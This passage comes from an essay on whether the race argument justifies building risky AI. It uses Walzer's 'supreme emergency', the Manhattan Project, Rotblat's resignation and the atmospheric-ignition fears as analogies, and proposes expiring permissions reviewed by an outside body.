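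An enemy could also use the same excuse, a possibility that *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers. If American officials may endanger the world because they fear domination by a Chinese superintelligence, Chinese officials may do so because they fear an American one. Each country's project would then create the emergency that the other country uses to justify its own. Walzer's conditions limit this problem only if somebody applies them honestly, and he warns that people at war commonly describe their enemies as uniquely terrible.

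His account also fits companies badly. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* states that his conditions require the state to be a victim of aggression and on the verge of a catastrophic defeat. A company that has lost customers to a careless competitor meets neither condition. It could argue that humanity as a whole faces the catastrophe, but it would then be claiming to act for humanity, which has not appointed it to do so.

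### The fear of a German bomb

Two chemists in Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, did the experiments in December 1938 that led to the discovery of nuclear fission. The New York Review of Books notes that Allied scientists therefore had good reason to worry that Germany was ahead in developing an atomic bomb. According to Walzer, the scientists urged President Roosevelt to begin, rather than simply accepting an assignment from the American government. Many were refugees from Europe who knew what a Nazi victory would mean.

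The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, but after war broke out he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues in Britain. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg treat his disclosure as a possible case of the unilateralist's curse, since other scientists may have made the same discovery and kept quiet. Rotblat wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. In 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build it, at Los Alamos.

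In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) finally explained in public why he had left. He recalls "a disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, came to dinner. By Rotblat's account, as the Nuclear Museum relates it, Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Talks with the physicist Niels Bohr also convinced Rotblat that the bomb would probably start an arms race. Late in 1944 it became clear that Germany had no bomb and had given up its programme, and Rotblat left before Christmas.

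Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. According to the CERN Courier, it was also common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb, yet few people questioned whether to continue. The scientists tested the bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan the next month. Albert Einstein, who had supported the programme at the start, later said that he "would never have lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

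Some people had doubted the German threat much earlier. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) says that British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb. They apparently made little effort to warn their American colleagues, who did not accept the little they were told. If this is right, the project continued for two years after some British scientists knew that its original justification had gone. In an interview quoted in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), Rotblat said he realised his fear was groundless as soon as he reached Los Alamos, because he saw how enormous an effort the bomb required even with American resources. He may have remembered his doubts as firmer than they were. But if he remembered correctly, even the man who resigned worked on the bomb for most of a year after he stopped believing in the reason for it.

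Nobody at Los Alamos had the job of stopping the project if Germany dropped out. The scientists who had called for the project did not control it, and the officials in charge had found other uses for the bomb. Rotblat could withdraw his own work, but the project could continue without his agreement.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Some of the physicists also worried that an atomic explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, describes how the project's leaders Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer decided that fear of a German bomb left them no choice but to press ahead while they tried to calculate the risk. Three physicists studied the question and found ignition very unlikely. They ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", which Häggström compares with a similar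 remark in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The comparison is slightly unfair to the people who ordered the test, since the physicists' report is dated 1946, a year after the test. But the doubts were older than the report, and a small group of officials and scientists decided in secret that everyone else should bear whatever risk remained.

According to a popular story, Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of ignition was below three in a million. The story rests on one interview, given long after the event, which the novelist Pearl Buck published in a magazine article in 1959. Later writers disagree about what the article reported. Nautilus gives three in a million as the limit. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* says that Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million, which is a ninth as large and is a result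 rather than a limit. When the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the figure of three in a million in 1975, Hans Bethe, a leading participant in the bomb project, denied that there had ever been such a probability. He wrote that ignition was "simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

According to Buck, Compton said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Suppose the bomb would have lowered the chance of Nazi rule by 10 percentage points. Someone who refused to build it at a three-in-a-million risk of extinction would have to think extinction more than 30,000 times as bad as Nazi rule, or treat the limit as a constraint that no threat from a rival could override. Few people would go that far, and a limit that low would rule out any AI project whose developer accepts the risk estimates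 common among people who worry about AI. Aaronson's 2% is more than 6,000 times that limit.

Bethe could also be certain that ignition would not happen, because physicists understood the relevant reactions well enough to rule it out. No AI developer can be that certain, because nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave.

Germany had surrendered two months before the test. If any doubt about ignition remained by then, the organisers could no longer excuse the risk by pointing to a German bomb.

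### When the permission lapses

A developer that relies on the race argument can lose its permission well before the rival's threat disappears. In the worked example, a developer whose system carried a 3.2% risk just met a required ratio of 5, because there was a 90% chance that the rival would build dangerous AI if the developer stayed out. Suppose that chance falls to 80% and nothing else changes. Staying out would then leave a 16% risk of extinction, and taking part would avert 6 percentage points of risk while imposing 1.6, a ratio of 3.75. A moderate who requires 5 would tell the developer to stop, while a consequentialist would tell it to continue until the rival's chance of building fell below 58%. The moderate's position resembles that of Walzer, who wanted the raids on cities to end once other ways of winning appeared, whether or not the raids could still shorten the war.

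The permission could end if the rival slows down, falls far behind or comes under an enforceable law, or if a safer way of restraining it appears. A new rival does not automatically renew the permission. Someone who founded a company to outdo a careless American competitor needs a new justification to race against China, just as the Manhattan Project needed one once its target was Japan.

Somebody therefore has to keep checking whether the emergency is over, and it should not be people who would lose money or status by finding that it is. Anthropic's Risk Reports could serve as regular checks, but its commitments to delay leave it free to continue when the evidence about its rivals is unclear. A right not to have risk imposed on you supports the opposite default. The permission would expire on a fixed date unless the developer could show an outside body, with new evidence, that the rival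 was still dangerous and that taking part still helped enough.

Under that default, a developer might have to stop because it could not prove a threat that was real, since rivals can hide their progress, as the Allies feared Germany was doing. The developer could reduce this danger by asking for a short extension while the outside body investigated. With no expiry date, the opposite mistake of continuing after the threat has ended is more likely, because a company that has hired thousands of people and promised investors a return will find it easy to believe that the threat persists.

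An expiry date on the permission cannot undo what a developer has already done. The developer can halt a training run or withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. Before it takes a step it cannot reverse, it has to show that the danger from its rival is likely to last as long as the danger it would create.
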